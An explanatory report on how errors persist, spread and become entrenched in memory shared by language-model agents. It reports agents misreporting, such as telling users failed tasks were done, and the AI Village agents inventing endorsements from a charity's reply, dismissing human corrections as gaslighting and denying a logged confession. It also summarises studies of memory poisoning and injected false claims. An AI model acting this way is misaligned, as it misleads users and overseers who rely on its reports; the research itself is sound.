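# How errors become entrenched in memory shared by language-model agents

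## How agents share a memory, and how an error in it can last

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model chooses actions, such as running code or searching the web, and reads the results before choosing again. Developers often run several agents as a team and give the team a *shared memory*, which is a store of text or records outside any one model that several agents can read and add to. Each item in it, such as a note, fact, plan, lesson or summary, is an *entry*.

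Sharing a memory saves work because an agent that starts today can use what another agent found out last week. It can also pick up the other agent's mistakes. If it builds on a mistake and stores its own result, the memory then holds more text that supports the mistake. Attackers also plant false entries on purpose, which researchers call memory poisoning, but this report is mainly about unintentional errors.

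### Why the context window is not enough

A model works from its weights, the numerical parameters set in training, and its context window, the text it can process at one time. Ordinary use does not change the weights. The context window empties when a session ends, and it is an unreliable store even during the session. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works on agents that carry information between sessions, collects evidence that models tend to overlook material in the middle of a long prompt and that the length they can use well is routinely far below the advertised one. A window that slides along an endless stream of text drops the oldest part.

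Agents have limited context windows, so they save information elsewhere. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey of multi-agent systems, describes how the memory manager MemGPT moves the least relevant passages from a nearly full window to an archive, much as an operating system moves pages of memory to disk.

An experiment at MIT gives an idea of how much such notes can help an agent. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) left coding agents on a simulated island for thirty hours each, resetting the session every hour and keeping only the agent's files. They then gave four tasks to 13 of these agents and to 13 newcomers that ran on the same model but had blank files. In one task, the experienced agents put an average of 10.3 objects on the island's highest point within an hour, compared with 3.5 for the newcomers. Because only the files differed, they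 must account for the gap. When the researchers deleted every mention of a technique for making extra blocks from one agent's files, the average number of towers it built fell from six to two, while its scores on the other three tasks did not change.

### What a store looks like

The simplest store is a folder of text files. Each agent on the island kept one file for a running log of events and another for knowledge and techniques. A reader opens a file or searches it for a word.

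Larger stores need a way to choose which entries to show, and a common one is search by similarity. Software converts each entry into a long list of numbers, called a vector, so that passages with similar meanings lie close together. It converts the reader's question in the same way and returns the nearest entries. *From Storage to Experience* (2026), a survey of memory mechanisms, treats this nearness as the basic measure of relevance in vector stores. Another survey, *The AI Hippocampus* (2026), reports that shared memories often take this form too, and cites a system whose agents pool pairs of prompts and answers for use with later prompts. Nearness measures similarity of topic, though, so a wrong answer can lie as close to a question as the right one.

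A task ledger is narrower. It lists open jobs with their deadlines and dependencies, so that a long piece of work can continue after a restart. According to Ding and colleagues, it typically fails when an agent resumes a job that someone has already finished or cancelled.

Other stores impose more structure. Tables have fixed columns, and knowledge graphs hold facts as links between named things, such as a service linked to a number by the relation "has limit". According to *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026), a record of an event may, for example, have a type, a summary, details and a time, while a record of a general fact may have a type, a summary and a source. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* describes a graph system, Zep, that records both when an event happened and when the system took in the information. The second time can help people work out which of two facts is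 current.

### From observation to write-back

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, reduce the traffic between agents and memory to three operations. Formation turns what an agent has just produced, such as a tool's output or a partial plan, into candidate entries. Evolution fits the candidates into the existing memory, which may involve merging or discarding. Retrieval selects the part of memory that bears on the present task and places it in the agent's context. The agent's next action is then

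a = π(o, m, Q),

where o is what the agent observes, m is the retrieved text, Q is the task and π is the agent's way of choosing. Observation and memory enter the same function side by side. Unless the text of m itself carries some sign of how well founded it is, nothing in the formula separates a measured value from a guess that another agent made a month ago.

In a team, the loop begins when an agent observes something and writes an entry about it. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues, 2026) defines a full write as having five parts: the writing agent, the content, the scope (who may see it), its place in time, and its *provenance*, the record of where it came from. Three of the paper's five authors work at the company Caura.ai, and the paper presents a functioning memory service, so the definition also serves as a design. Many stores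 hold much less. The paper uses the term "provenance collapse" for cases where an agent retrieves a fact and cannot trace it to a writer, a source or a date.

Next the store accepts the entry, often without any check, since a plain vector database stores whatever an agent sends. Where a check exists, it is called a *write gate*, or admission rule. In *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a test bed in which six agents work for six rounds over one store. A gate can admit a claim, ask for more evidence, keep the claim private to its author or abstain. Only an admitted claim enters the store, and every agent can retrieve it from the following round. A production service may be quicker. In the one that Margalit and colleagues measured, an entry written in the service's "strong" mode became visible to authorized readers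 after about the time of one search, which leaves little time to catch an error before other agents can read it.

Retrieval shows the entry to a second agent, which may or may not use it. *Adoption* means that the agent asserts what the entry contains or acts on it. *From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes two forms of adoption. In the first, the agent's output logically implies the claim. In the second, the output rests on the claim as a hidden premise, so the conclusion or action would fail without it. The second form is easy to miss because a plan can depend on a number that does not appear in it, and a search for the number will not find the plan.

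In *write-back*, the second agent stores in the shared memory something it derived from what it read. A third agent may then find two entries that agree, but as Li and colleagues point out, restating a retrieved claim adds agreement without adding independent evidence. *Lineage* is the chain of copying or derivation that links an entry to its original source, and *corroboration* is support from a source whose errors are independent of the first source's. Lineage is hard to trace in Li and colleagues' test bed because the store logs which entries an agent retrieved but not which of them its new claim restates, so the agent has to declare that itself.

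### A rate limit that nobody checked

From here on, this report uses an invented example. A team of agents has to copy a supplier's catalogue of 240,000 products overnight through the supplier's API, the interface programs use to request data. Each product takes one request, and the supplier allows 60 requests a minute.

Agent A finds an old documentation page that mentions ten requests a second. It converts this to 600 requests a minute and records that figure in the shared memory as the API's limit, with a link to the page. Agent B retrieves the note and plans a job with ten workers, each sending one request a second, to finish in six hours and forty minutes. (At the real limit, the job would take nearly three days.) Agent C, which reviews the plan, looks up the limit in the shared memory, finds A's note, and writes "confirmed: 600". C has checked the plan against the note but hasn't checked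 the note itself. Later, a routine step called *consolidation* condenses the notes into a summary that keeps only the number, without the link to the page.

| Point in the loop | What could have stopped the error |
|---|---|
| A reads the old page | Looking for the page's date, or for a current page |
| A words the entry | Labelling its *epistemic status*, that is, how well founded it is: inferred, not observed |
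| The store accepts the entry | A write gate that demands a current source |
| B plans around the entry | Opening the link, or asking the supplier's server for its present limit |
| C writes "confirmed" | Following the lineage back to one old page and finding no corroboration |
| A summary replaces the notes | Keeping the link and the word "inferred" next to the number |
| The server starts to refuse requests | Treating the refusals as evidence against the entry, then withdrawing it and B's plan together (*retraction*) |

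The error is easiest to fix before B reads the note, when only one line needs correcting. After C's review, the note, the plan and the confirmation all need correcting, and after the summary, the text that agents read no longer includes the link back to the old page. Research has paid less attention to stopping errors at these later stages. Among the 435 works that Ding and colleagues coded, 269 touch on retrieval and 200 on writing, but only 87 touch on validating entries, 66 on forgetting them and 27 on rolling back what a bad entry has caused. Ding and colleagues call their collection a scoped map, not a census, and a count of topics doesn't measure quality, but the choice of papers can't easily explain a tenfold gap between retrieval and rollback.

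### False facts, stale facts and bad plans

A's entry was false on the day A wrote it. If the supplier had actually allowed 600 requests at that time and cut the limit a month later, the entry would have been true at first and then gone out of date, or become *stale*. Checking entries as they are written can, at least in principle, catch false ones, but not ones that go stale later, because those are still true when they are checked.

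Notes in shared memory often go out of date when the world changes faster than agents update them. Margalit and colleagues give the example of a customer's shipping address, which one agent updates while another keeps retrieving the old one. Ding and colleagues cite a study in which ordinary retrieval over changing knowledge returned out-of-date facts 15 to 40 percent of the time. The problem can get worse if a note also loses a qualifying word. *Manufactured Confidence* (2026) found that, even without an attacker, a remark that was once true can go out of date, lose its hedge and become a settled fact, and that agents then carried the error forward on all five models in the study.

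B's plan is different because a plan is neither true nor false. It can fail because it rests on a false fact, as here, but it can also fail when every fact behind it is correct. One of the island agents that Cloos and colleagues studied had discovered that a block flies much higher if thrown during a jump. Deleting this technique from the agent's files raised the time it needed to land a block on the highest point from 60 seconds to 19 minutes. But the same deletion improved its score on the task of collecting as many objects there as possible, apparently because it went back to carrying and placing them, which was slower but more reliable than throwing. Ding and colleagues describe a further weakness of lessons, which is that an agent may draw a general rule from one failed attempt and store it without testing whether it holds.

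### Staying, spreading and taking root

Three things can happen to a faulty entry once it is in the store, and it helps to measure them separately.

*Persistence* means only that the entry stays, so it can occur even if no other agent reads the entry. Cloos and colleagues kept each agent alone on its island and found that agents rarely deleted what they had written. The system also had no *pruning*, which is deletion by a rule, such as one based on age or disuse. One agent had wrongly recorded that the command for placing blocks could not stack them reliably and that throwing them was the better method. It was among the weakest tower builders of the experienced group. After the researchers erased every mention of this error from its files, the agent built significantly taller towers over five one-hour runs. Errors do not always persist, however. Another agent had recorded as fact that a certain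 rock could not be placed, but it tried again from a greater height and succeeded.

The paper suggests that agents might correct such errors by sharing what they found, since different agents tend to record different mistakes. That seems right as long as each agent reports its own experience, but in the catalogue example, C shares what A found.

*Propagation* means that other agents read the entry and take something from it. This can happen even if the entry contains no false sentence. *Memory Contagion* (2026) examines stores of *trajectories*, the records of what an agent did and observed on a task. If the program that scored the first agents gave higher scores to long answers, the stored trajectories contain long answers, and a later agent that retrieves them learns to write long answers even though its own scoring program doesn't favor them. The study detected the effect when 20 percent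 of the stored memories carried the bias. It also reports that the effect does not occur in all agent systems.

*Entrenchment* is the hardest to establish. A false entry is entrenched when it persists because later readers rely on it, restate it or build on it, so that their work has to change before the error is gone. Xie and colleagues offer a model of something close to this, for agents that exchange messages. Let s be the probability that a given agent adopts a false claim in the current round. In the next round it is

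s′ = (1 − δ)s + (1 − s)f.

Here δ is the chance that an agent drops the claim, through forgetting, self-correction or an outside check, and f is the chance that at least one of the agents it hears from passes the claim on. If each such agent j holds the claim with probability sⱼ and passes it on with probability β, then f = 1 − ∏(1 − βsⱼ). A claim that few agents hold will spread when βρ > δ, where ρ grows with the density of connections (in a team of six who all read one another, ρ is 5). In this model, false consensus means that the average of s across the team stays above a chosen threshold for a set number of rounds.

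In the best-fitting version of the model, β ranged from 0.37 to 0.92 across four ways of connecting the agents in a team, while δ ranged only from 0 to 0.025. Agents readily adopted the claim and almost never dropped it. The researchers had injected the claims, and the agents passed messages instead of consulting a lasting store, so the figures do not carry over directly to a case like the rate limit.

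Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) study a setup closer to shared memory in *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks*, because their agents have both private memories and a shared, searchable collection of web pages. The researchers instructed one agent to promote a fabricated claim to five honest ones. An honest agent that accepted the claim published an article supporting it, which the others could then find. At round 5 the researchers silenced the fabricator but left the articles and memories in place. By round 10, acceptance among the honest agents had changed by at most 0.8 percentage points for both small models tested and at every level of plausibility. For Qwen3-8B and the most plausible claims, acceptance was 95.5 percent at both rounds.

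So a claim can persist after its source is gone, even if the agents that sustain it intend no harm. It is less clear whether the honest agents' own articles sustain it. In another variant, acceptance stayed high even when honest agents never published anything, which suggests that the original articles and the private memories can account for much of that acceptance. Write-back adds to the apparent evidence for the claim, but it was not essential in this setting.

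Whether an error lasts depends largely on the next agent to read it. At the end of each run, Li and colleagues questioned an agent that could consult only the shared memory. When the memory held a false claim and nothing that contradicted it, the agent asserted the claim in 97 to 99 percent of probes in all four model families, one of which was Claude Opus 5. Unlike this agent, C in the catalogue example had a second source but did not consult it.

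## Why later agents believe what they find in memory

An agent that writes an entry has usually seen more than it writes down. In the catalogue example, agent B reads A's note without A's evidence, any doubts A had, or a second source to compare the note with. B could look for all three, but it has no particular reason to.

### What the reader is missing

The AI Village, a project run by the research initiative AI Digest, shows how an agent's doubts disappear from its memory. In the project, a group of agents (currently 27, on models from several companies) work toward common goals and share a group chat. Kozobarich, who followed the project as an outside observer, describes how their memory works in *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*. After 40 actions, an agent decides what to add to its memory file. When the file grows too long, the agent summarizes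 it, and the next session starts with the summary in the prompt. One agent, running on DeepSeek-V3.2, wrote, "Tomorrow, I will read my own memory and I will believe it." Within a session, agents often catch their own mistakes by comparing what they think they did with the log of what they did. But after enough summaries, only the conclusion remains, such as a note that some issue is resolved, and the agent takes it as given.

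That agent was reading its own notes, but an agent reading a shared store may not know that someone else wrote the entry. Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, gave four agents short arithmetic tasks and a store. The prompt described the store as an aid to each agent's own work, and nobody told the agents that they shared it. Listing the store returned the names of entries, and reading an entry returned its value but not its author. Two of the agents each held half of a calculation and needed the other's result to finish, so to answer correctly they had to use a number without being told who wrote it. In one comparison, both agents in the pair answered correctly in 49 of 50 runs with a shared store, and in none of 50 when each had a private one. In a second version of the experiment, built independently by another researcher,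 the counts were 47 and none.

The numbers happened to be correct, so trusting them worked. One agent in the same experiment did reject an entry. It had to find the eighth term of a sequence and found an entry named "eighth_term" with the value 77, which another agent had stored for a different sequence. The agent had already worked out 52, so it noted that 77 was wrong and submitted 52. It could check the value by itself, but the agents in the pair could not check theirs, and B cannot work out a supplier's rate limit by reasoning either.

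### A relevant note reads as part of the task

A model receives its instructions, its task and the retrieved entries as one text. In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) measured how false passages in that text affect accuracy. They had a model write misleading passages for 1,142 questions about common sense, morals and facts. They then added the passages to the prompts of three open-weight models as extra information, without warning that they might be false. Accuracy fell by 12 to 43 percentage points. With one exception, it changed by at most 6 points when the added text was filler or a passage, true or false, about something else.

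The researchers wrote each false claim in eight styles, including rumor, satire and propaganda, and found that style made little difference to the damage. The damage depended mainly on whether the passage was false and relevant to the question. This is a problem for shared memory because retrieval delivers a false entry to the agents whose questions it seems to answer.

Agents sometimes accept a claim even when they know enough to question it. Becker and colleagues describe a test by Devharsh Trivedi in which models reviewed a forensic examiner's conclusion that rested on an unsupported claim about Windows 10. The models had the knowledge to object, but most of them confirmed the conclusion, much as agent C wrote "confirmed: 600". A short warning helps somewhat. When every agent in a team of three had read the false passage, adding one sentence to warn them that the extra information might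 be unreliable raised the accuracy of the team's vote by up to 18 points. The warning did not significantly reduce accuracy when the passage was true.

Entries can also read as instructions. Xie and colleagues inserted false claims as messages into teams built with six common software frameworks. Plainly stated claims rarely reached the team's final product, although in one setting they did in 47 percent of tasks. When worded as cooperative instructions that suited the task, the claims reached the final product in 85 to 100 percent of tasks in five of the frameworks, and in 32 to 52 percent in the sixth. These were simulated attacks, but honest notes often have the same form. For example, "Run ten workers, the limit is 600" is meant as a helpful instruction but gives the wrong limit.

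### False records in the AI Village

The agents in the Village once invented a document and spent a day searching for it. When humans told them that it did not exist, they took the correction for gaslighting. The logs contained plenty of searching and debate about the document, but no evidence that anyone had ever written it. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.5 later summarized the episode in a history of the Village, calling it a formative moment in which the agents chose to trust "their collective experience over official pronouncements". A newcomer who reads that history learns what the agents concluded, but not that the document was imaginary.

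Another case began with a real email. As part of a project to reduce global poverty, the agents built a web tool that checks whether people qualify for benefits and offered it to charities. Heifer International sent a polite refusal, which was probably automated. The agents treated it as "social proof" that the tool was useful and recorded in memory that all future outreach should mention the reply. By the end of the campaign, they were telling prospects that Heifer's teams used the tool to check the eligibility of more than 100 million potential beneficiaries, that it cut manual screening time by 90 percent, and that Heifer had praised its potential for addiction recovery programs. Rereading the email would have exposed these errors, but an agent could cite Heifer's reply, as the memory entry instructed, without opening it.

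The third record concerns one of the agents. The agents were building a role-playing game in which a secret saboteur tried to slip references to eggs into the code, and the group could vote out a suspect. A technical fault hit the agent called Claude Code, and the others voted it out. The next day, an administrator explained that the fault had been real. The agents acknowledged this but let their vote stand, and one of them later recorded in memory that Claude Code had been "falsely claiming platform issues". That agent had been present for the correction but left it out of the entry, so a later reader sees only the accusation.

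Agents do not always believe the record, however. In the same game, Claude Sonnet 4.5 let slip in the chat that it was a saboteur and then denied having said so. Another agent produced the timestamped logs, but Sonnet kept denying it, and some of the others could not find the message. Eventually the agent that had first noticed the confession apologized for spreading unverified information. Kozobarich concludes that the agents begin to treat agreement among themselves as evidence, which would explain why they believed in the imaginary document and doubted a real message. The Village isn't a controlled experiment, and observers tend to report striking episodes, so these cases don't show how common such errors are.

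### How a group can override what an agent knows

Xu, An and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents "Misremember" Collectively*, tested under controlled conditions how a group's agreement influences an agent. They call this influence the Mandela effect, after the widespread false memory that Nelson Mandela died in prison in the 1980s. For each of the 4,838 multiple-choice questions in their benchmark, the researchers first asked an agent alone, then exposed it to a group that argued for a plausible wrong answer, and asked again.

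In the generic version, the group members had no assigned roles and took turns supporting the wrong answer. The other version had five roles. One agent proposed the wrong answer, another supplied invented details, a third agreed in order to suggest a majority, a fourth posed as an expert, and a fifth expressed doubts before agreeing. The researchers asked the second question either in the same conversation or later in a new one, where the agent saw only a short summary of the conclusions reached. The later test resembles reading a memory entry.

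The main measure is the reality shift rate, which is the share of the questions the agent answered correctly alone that it got wrong after the discussion. The table gives results for six of the 13 models, in percent.

| Model | Errors when asked alone | Shift, generic group, same conversation | Shift, generic group, from summary | Shift, five roles, same conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 17.6 | 27.4 | 3.0 | 31.0 |
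| Claude 4 Sonnet | 20.5 | 15.5 | 11.3 | 35.2 |
| GPT-4o | 26.0 | 46.0 | 36.5 | 56.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 32.0 | 53.3 | 49.4 | 63.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 25.5 | 67.0 | 47.7 | 68.7 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 44.6 | 61.7 | 85.1 | 99.5 |

With the generic group, the summary weakened the effect in 12 of the 13 models, perhaps because it leaves out the persuasive conversation. Seven models still gave up more than 40 percent of their correct answers after reading it. The table omits the five-role group's results from summaries because the paper's figures for them conflict. For GPT-5, the paper reports a shift of 1.67 percent, which would put the overall error rate at 19 percent or less, but it also reports an error rate of 39.33 percent. The figures for most of the other models conflict in the same way.

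Agents often gave up correct answers even on subjects they knew well. Across the models, agents asked alone got only 9.4 percent of general-knowledge questions wrong, yet the generic group overturned 48 percent of their correct answers in conversation. For GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, a single other agent was enough to produce a shift of about 37 percent, and the effect leveled off at around 56 percent with seven. The five-role group was most effective with six members and stopped working at nine or more. Xu and colleagues suspect that so much coordinated agreement made the agent suspicious.

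Both prompting and training reduced the effect. Telling GPT-4o to settle on an answer from its own knowledge and justify any departure from it cut its shift in conversation with the generic group from 46.0 to 17.8 percent. A prompt to examine how the others were arguing cut it to 26.5 percent. Training Llama 3.1-8B only on examples of successful resistance reduced its shift under the five-role group from 99.5 to 18.2 percent, but the model then abandoned 38.5 percent of its correct answers when the group was right. Adding examples of good advice to the training data lowered that loss to 1.1 percent, while the shift under the five-role group rose only to 21.5 percent.

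These defenses rely on the agent already knowing the answer, since the shift rate counts only questions the agent answered correctly on its own. Much of what agents put in shared memory is local knowledge that no model could have learned in training, such as a supplier's rate limit, so a later agent has no answer of its own to anchor to.

Xie and colleagues tested how far one error spreads through a team of agents by planting an outdated notice about a change of data source in one agent's standing instructions. In five of the six frameworks every agent adopted the error, and in the sixth, LangChain, 89 percent did. It spread even in teams that included a reviewer. However, the test favored the error in two ways. Standing instructions carry more authority than a note from another agent, and the detection software counted an agent as having adopted the error if its output contained a marker,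 unless the agent explicitly rejected the error.

How far an error spread depended heavily on where it began. In LangGraph, an error planted in the supervising agent reached the whole team, while one planted in a worker reached 9.7 percent of it. In CrewAI, the figures were 100 and 15.9 percent. A shared memory that every agent consults is more like the supervisor than a worker in this respect. Errors also take more work to repair the longer they go uncorrected. By the second step, an average of one round of messages carried the error, and by the sixth, 3.9 rounds did.

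The researchers' remedy is a software layer that checks messages between agents. It splits each message into single claims and compares them with a graph of claims it has already confirmed. It passes claims that follow from the graph and returns claims that contradict it to the sender, along with the conflicting evidence. Depending on its setting, it either marks the rest as uncertain or checks them against a knowledge base. Across the simulated attacks, the layer kept the error out of the final product in 89 percent of tasks in its fastest mode and 94 percent in its strictest, compared with 32 percent when agents only reviewed their own output before sending it. Self-review adds no evidence, and in most of the tests with disguised claims it succeeded less than 15 percent of the time. The strictest mode used more than four times as many tokens (the units of text that models process) as self-review.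 When the layer checked claims but let the messages through anyway, the success rate was only 3 percent.

### Errors that fade, and errors that nobody reads

Passing text from agent to agent can reduce the unsupported or false claims in it. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) ran 500 chains of two or three agents on topics such as photosynthesis and the Roman Empire. Each agent saw the original question and any earlier answers, then wrote a new answer. In the three-agent chains, a score for unsupported or false claims, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.422 at the first agent to 0.272 at the last. The researchers also tracked individual claims from one agent to the next, and classed 54.6 percent of the transitions as corrections or weakenings and 7.3 percent as amplifications. Factual accuracy fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769, partly because agents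 also deleted or distorted some true claims.

The order of the models may explain part of the improvement. GPT-5.3's average score matches that of the first agents to six decimal places, and Llama-3-70B's matches that of the third agents, which implies that each model always had the same place in the chain. The last answers may be better because a more careful model wrote them. The topics also came from general knowledge, so a later agent could often recognize a mistake. Agents B and C would have no general knowledge of the rate limit to check it against.

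A group can also outvote a misinformed member without convincing it. When only one of three agents had read the false passage, the teams that Becker and colleagues tested stayed fairly accurate. Discussion was not the reason, since they did no better than a majority vote among three samples of the model that did not communicate, and they did worse on moral questions. In teams of five, only 10 to 36 percent of the misinformed agents that started with a wrong answer ended with the right one. Adding an agent that listed unsupported claims before the vote never improved the result.

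A team can outvote a misled agent only while most of its members have not read the false passage, and shared memory can give every agent the same entry. When all three agents had read the passage, the team's accuracy was 16 to 45 points below that of a single agent that hadn't. In this case, discussion raised accuracy by up to 24 points over a vote without discussion, but it did not make up the loss.

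An error in an entry that nobody reads has no effect, and much of what agents write goes unread. Kozobarich found that the Village's agents wrote onboarding guides without pointing newcomers to them, and lists of lessons that they later had to learn again. They can search the Village's history but rarely do. Abrahamsson and colleagues found that whether agents read one another's entries can depend on a single sentence in the prompt. With the instruction "check your workspace again before submitting", agents running on GPT-6 Astra read one another's entries in 50 of 50 runs. Without it, they did so in only one of 50, because they checked the store once, at the start, before their partners had written anything. When another agent's entry was in view, though, agents of all the models concerned nearly always read it (in 493 of 501 runs).

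The danger of a false entry depends partly on where it is stored. Agents see an entry every session if it is in a memory file that the system always loads, but they see an archived entry only when a search returns it. An error that has gone unread in an archive can still turn up in a later search.

### Can many readers make up for careless ones?

Suppose that each reader challenges a false entry with probability c, and that one challenge is enough to remove it. If the readers act independently, the entry survives n of them with probability

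S = (1 − c)ⁿ.

For c = 0.03 and n = 20, this is 0.97²⁰, so the entry has about a 54 percent chance of outlasting twenty readers. The chance falls below half after 23 readers. If c were 0.10, only about 12 percent of such entries would survive twenty readers. The value 0.03 is an assumption, but it is roughly consistent with Li and colleagues' finding that the agents they questioned asserted an uncontested false entry in 97 to 99 percent of probes. The formula can understate an entry's chance of survival because it assumes that every challenge succeeds, whereas the humans' challenge to the imaginary document failed. It also leaves out readers that write the entry back, adding copies that look like further evidence.

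Independence is the more doubtful assumption. Agents built on the same model share its weights, so they have the same gaps in knowledge and tend to interpret text the same way. If they also retrieve the same entry into similar prompts, they differ only in their tasks and in the randomness in how the model picks words. If one agent misses an error, the next probably will too.

Suppose that one false entry in ten is of a kind the model tends to notice, so that each reader challenges it with probability 0.3, and that no reader ever challenges the other nine. The average chance of a challenge is still 0.03, but the share of entries that survive twenty readers is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.7²⁰, or about 0.90, compared with 0.54 if every entry had the average chance. Further readers hardly change this share. More generally, variation in the chance of a challenge, c, around a fixed average always raises the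 average survival after n readers, because (1 − c)ⁿ is a convex function of c for n > 1.

Voting results in Becker and colleagues' study are indirect evidence that samples from one model tend to make the same mistakes, although the study did not set out to measure this. On a question with two options, a majority vote among three independent voters who are each right 80 percent of the time would be right about 90 percent of the time. In the study, when there were no false passages, the accuracy of a majority vote among three samples from one model differed from a single agent's by at most 4 points.

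Mixing models should help with errors that some models would recognize and others would not, but it helps less when all the readers lack the same evidence. The Village's agents ran on models from several companies and still went along with the imaginary document, because they all relied on the same conversation and logs. In the catalogue example, other models would know no more about the supplier's limit than B does, but a query to the supplier's server could settle it.

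## How mistaken plans and lessons reproduce themselves

An agent can find out whether the limit is 60 or 600 requests a minute by sending one request to the supplier's server. A lesson such as "for bulk copying, run ten workers and retry whatever the server refuses" is harder to check, partly because it can seem to work. On a catalogue of 3,000 products, an agent that follows it sends 600 requests a minute and the server refuses 540 of them, but the job still finishes in fifty minutes, which is as fast as the limit allows. On a larger job, the same request rate might get the team's account blocked. The log of the small job shows only that it succeeded, so the next agent with a catalogue to copy has a precedent for using the same bad plan.

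### Agents repeat the nearest precedent

Many agents keep a memory of finished tasks, with each task stored alongside the agent's output. When a new task arrives, the agent retrieves the entries with the most similar tasks and uses them as examples. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) found that the more a retrieved task resembles the new one, the more the agent's output resembles the stored output. They call this *experience-following*. Agents copy wrong outputs as well as right ones, and an agent that copies a mistake and stores the result adds a second copy of the mistake to its memory.

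The researchers studied three agents, running mostly on the small model GPT-4o-mini. EHRAgent writes code to answer clinicians' questions from hospital records, AgentDriver plans a car's path over the next few seconds, and CIC-IoT Agent identifies attacks in network traffic. Each agent started with 100 to 180 records in memory and worked through 1,200 to 2,392 tasks under one of four rules for adding new records. The fixed-memory rule added none, and "add-all" stored every run. Coarse selection stored only the runs that a language model judged successful. Strict selection stored only those that matched the known right answer, to simulate a careful human reviewer. The table gives the percentage of tasks each agent got right, with the final number of records in brackets.

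| Rule for adding records | EHRAgent | AgentDriver | CIC-IoT Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed memory | 16.9 (100) | 40.5 (180) | 60.3 (100) |
| Add-all | 13.0 (2,411) | 32.5 (2,125) | 60.0 (1,300) |
| Coarse selection | 31.4 (1,881) | 37.0 (1,161) | 60.7 (1,083) |
| Strict selection | 38.9 (1,012) | 50.9 (1,178) | 63.3 (860) |

EHRAgent and AgentDriver did worse when they stored everything than when they stored nothing. Coarse selection nearly doubled EHRAgent's score, but AgentDriver still scored lower than it did with a fixed memory.

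To see how much of this came from mistakes in the records, the researchers ran AgentDriver again with the same retrieved examples but replaced each stored path with the correct one. The corrected version did better from the start. Under add-all and coarse selection, its lead grew as the agent completed more tasks, as one would expect if errors compound. Under strict selection, the lead shrank, and after about 2,000 tasks the agent using its own records had overtaken the corrected version.

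Xiong and colleagues also tested rules for deleting records. One rule removed records that the agent had rarely or never retrieved in the last 200 or 300 tasks. With strict evaluation, it shrank the memories by 60 to 83 percent and changed the scores by at most 1.5 points. Another rule removed a record if it had served as an example at least five times and the results had been poor on average. This raised EHRAgent's score from 38.9 to 42.7 percent, AgentDriver's from 50.9 to 51.8, and CIC-IoT Agent's from 63.3 to 67.7. Using both rules left only 248, 323 and 82 records, with scores of 42.9, 49.8 and 63.5 percent. (The paper's formula for the combination deletes a record only if it fails both tests, but the small memories suggest that failing either one was enough.)

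Deleting records based on results can hurt performance if the evaluator is unreliable. With the coarse evaluator, it lowered AgentDriver's score from 37.0 to 34.0 percent and CIC-IoT Agent's from 60.7 to 53.1 percent, well below CIC-IoT Agent's score with a fixed memory. The same model that had let bad runs into memory also judged which records had been useful, and it sometimes deleted good ones. The strict evaluator avoided this because it had the correct answers, which an agent doing real work doesn't have. Its scores therefore show what selection could achieve with a near-perfect evaluator.

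### Newer models still copy outdated calls

Most of those 2025 results come from a model that is long outdated, but later work has found similar copying in newer models. Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Experience Rot*, tested six models, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash and MiniMax-M3. An agent first completed a task with a small online service, such as scheduling a meeting. The researchers then changed one detail of the service without announcing it and gave the agent another task of the same kind. In one case, they renamed the participants field from "attendees" to "guests". The service still accepted calls that used the old name, but it ignored the field and stored a meeting without participants.

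When the documentation was complete, agents new to the service succeeded in 88 to 100 percent of tasks. Agents with outdated experience succeeded in 26 to 49 percent, reaching 49 percent when they could see the tool's current definition with the new field name or values. Some changes reversed the meaning of a number, such as whether priority 1 is the highest or the lowest. When the documentation did not explain the number, agents without experience succeeded in 63 percent of tasks, those with valid experience in 100 percent, and those with outdated experience in 23 percent.

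Agents with experience had largely stopped checking the documentation, searching it before acting in at most 6 percent of runs. In 347 of the 348 failures with complete documentation, the agent told the user that the task was done. An agent that saves its own verdict on each run would record these failures as successes.

The effect was strongest when the earlier task was still in the conversation, where outdated experience lowered the success rate by 53 percentage points compared with valid experience. The drop was 20 to 30 points when the agent relied on a memory file, retrieved notes or a saved script. The success rate of agents with outdated experience fell from 46 percent after one earlier task to 26 percent after ten. The agents used their own experience with small, artificial services, so the study does not show how readily agents copy one another's calls.

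A notice that the service had changed raised success only from 46 to 50 percent. An instruction to read the documentation, placed next to the request, raised success to 99 percent, but it hardly helped when the documentation lacked the answer. In that case, telling agents to check what the service had stored and correct any mismatch raised success from 23 to 69 percent, though they needed more than three times as many model calls as agents with valid experience.

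Agents can also copy good habits. When the researchers replaced the agent's own earlier task with a handwritten one that ended by checking the result, agents copied the check in 84 percent of runs and succeeded in 88 percent. A shared memory of runs that include such checks might therefore spread the checks along with the calls.

Recording that an action failed may not stop agents from repeating it. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) examined small models immediately after a failed call. Before the failure, that call was not the model's most likely next action on any test item, but afterward it was the most likely on a large fraction of them.

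### Why one outcome can teach the wrong lesson

Instead of storing whole runs, an agent can condense them into rules, which are shorter and apply to more tasks. But a run usually has only a single label, success or failure, so the agent writing the rule has to guess which of the run's many actions caused the outcome. In the catalogue example, it might credit the ten workers for a success that came from the retries.

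*SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, cites a benchmark in which skills curated by people raised success rates by an average of 16.2 percentage points, while skills that agents wrote for themselves lowered them by 1.3.

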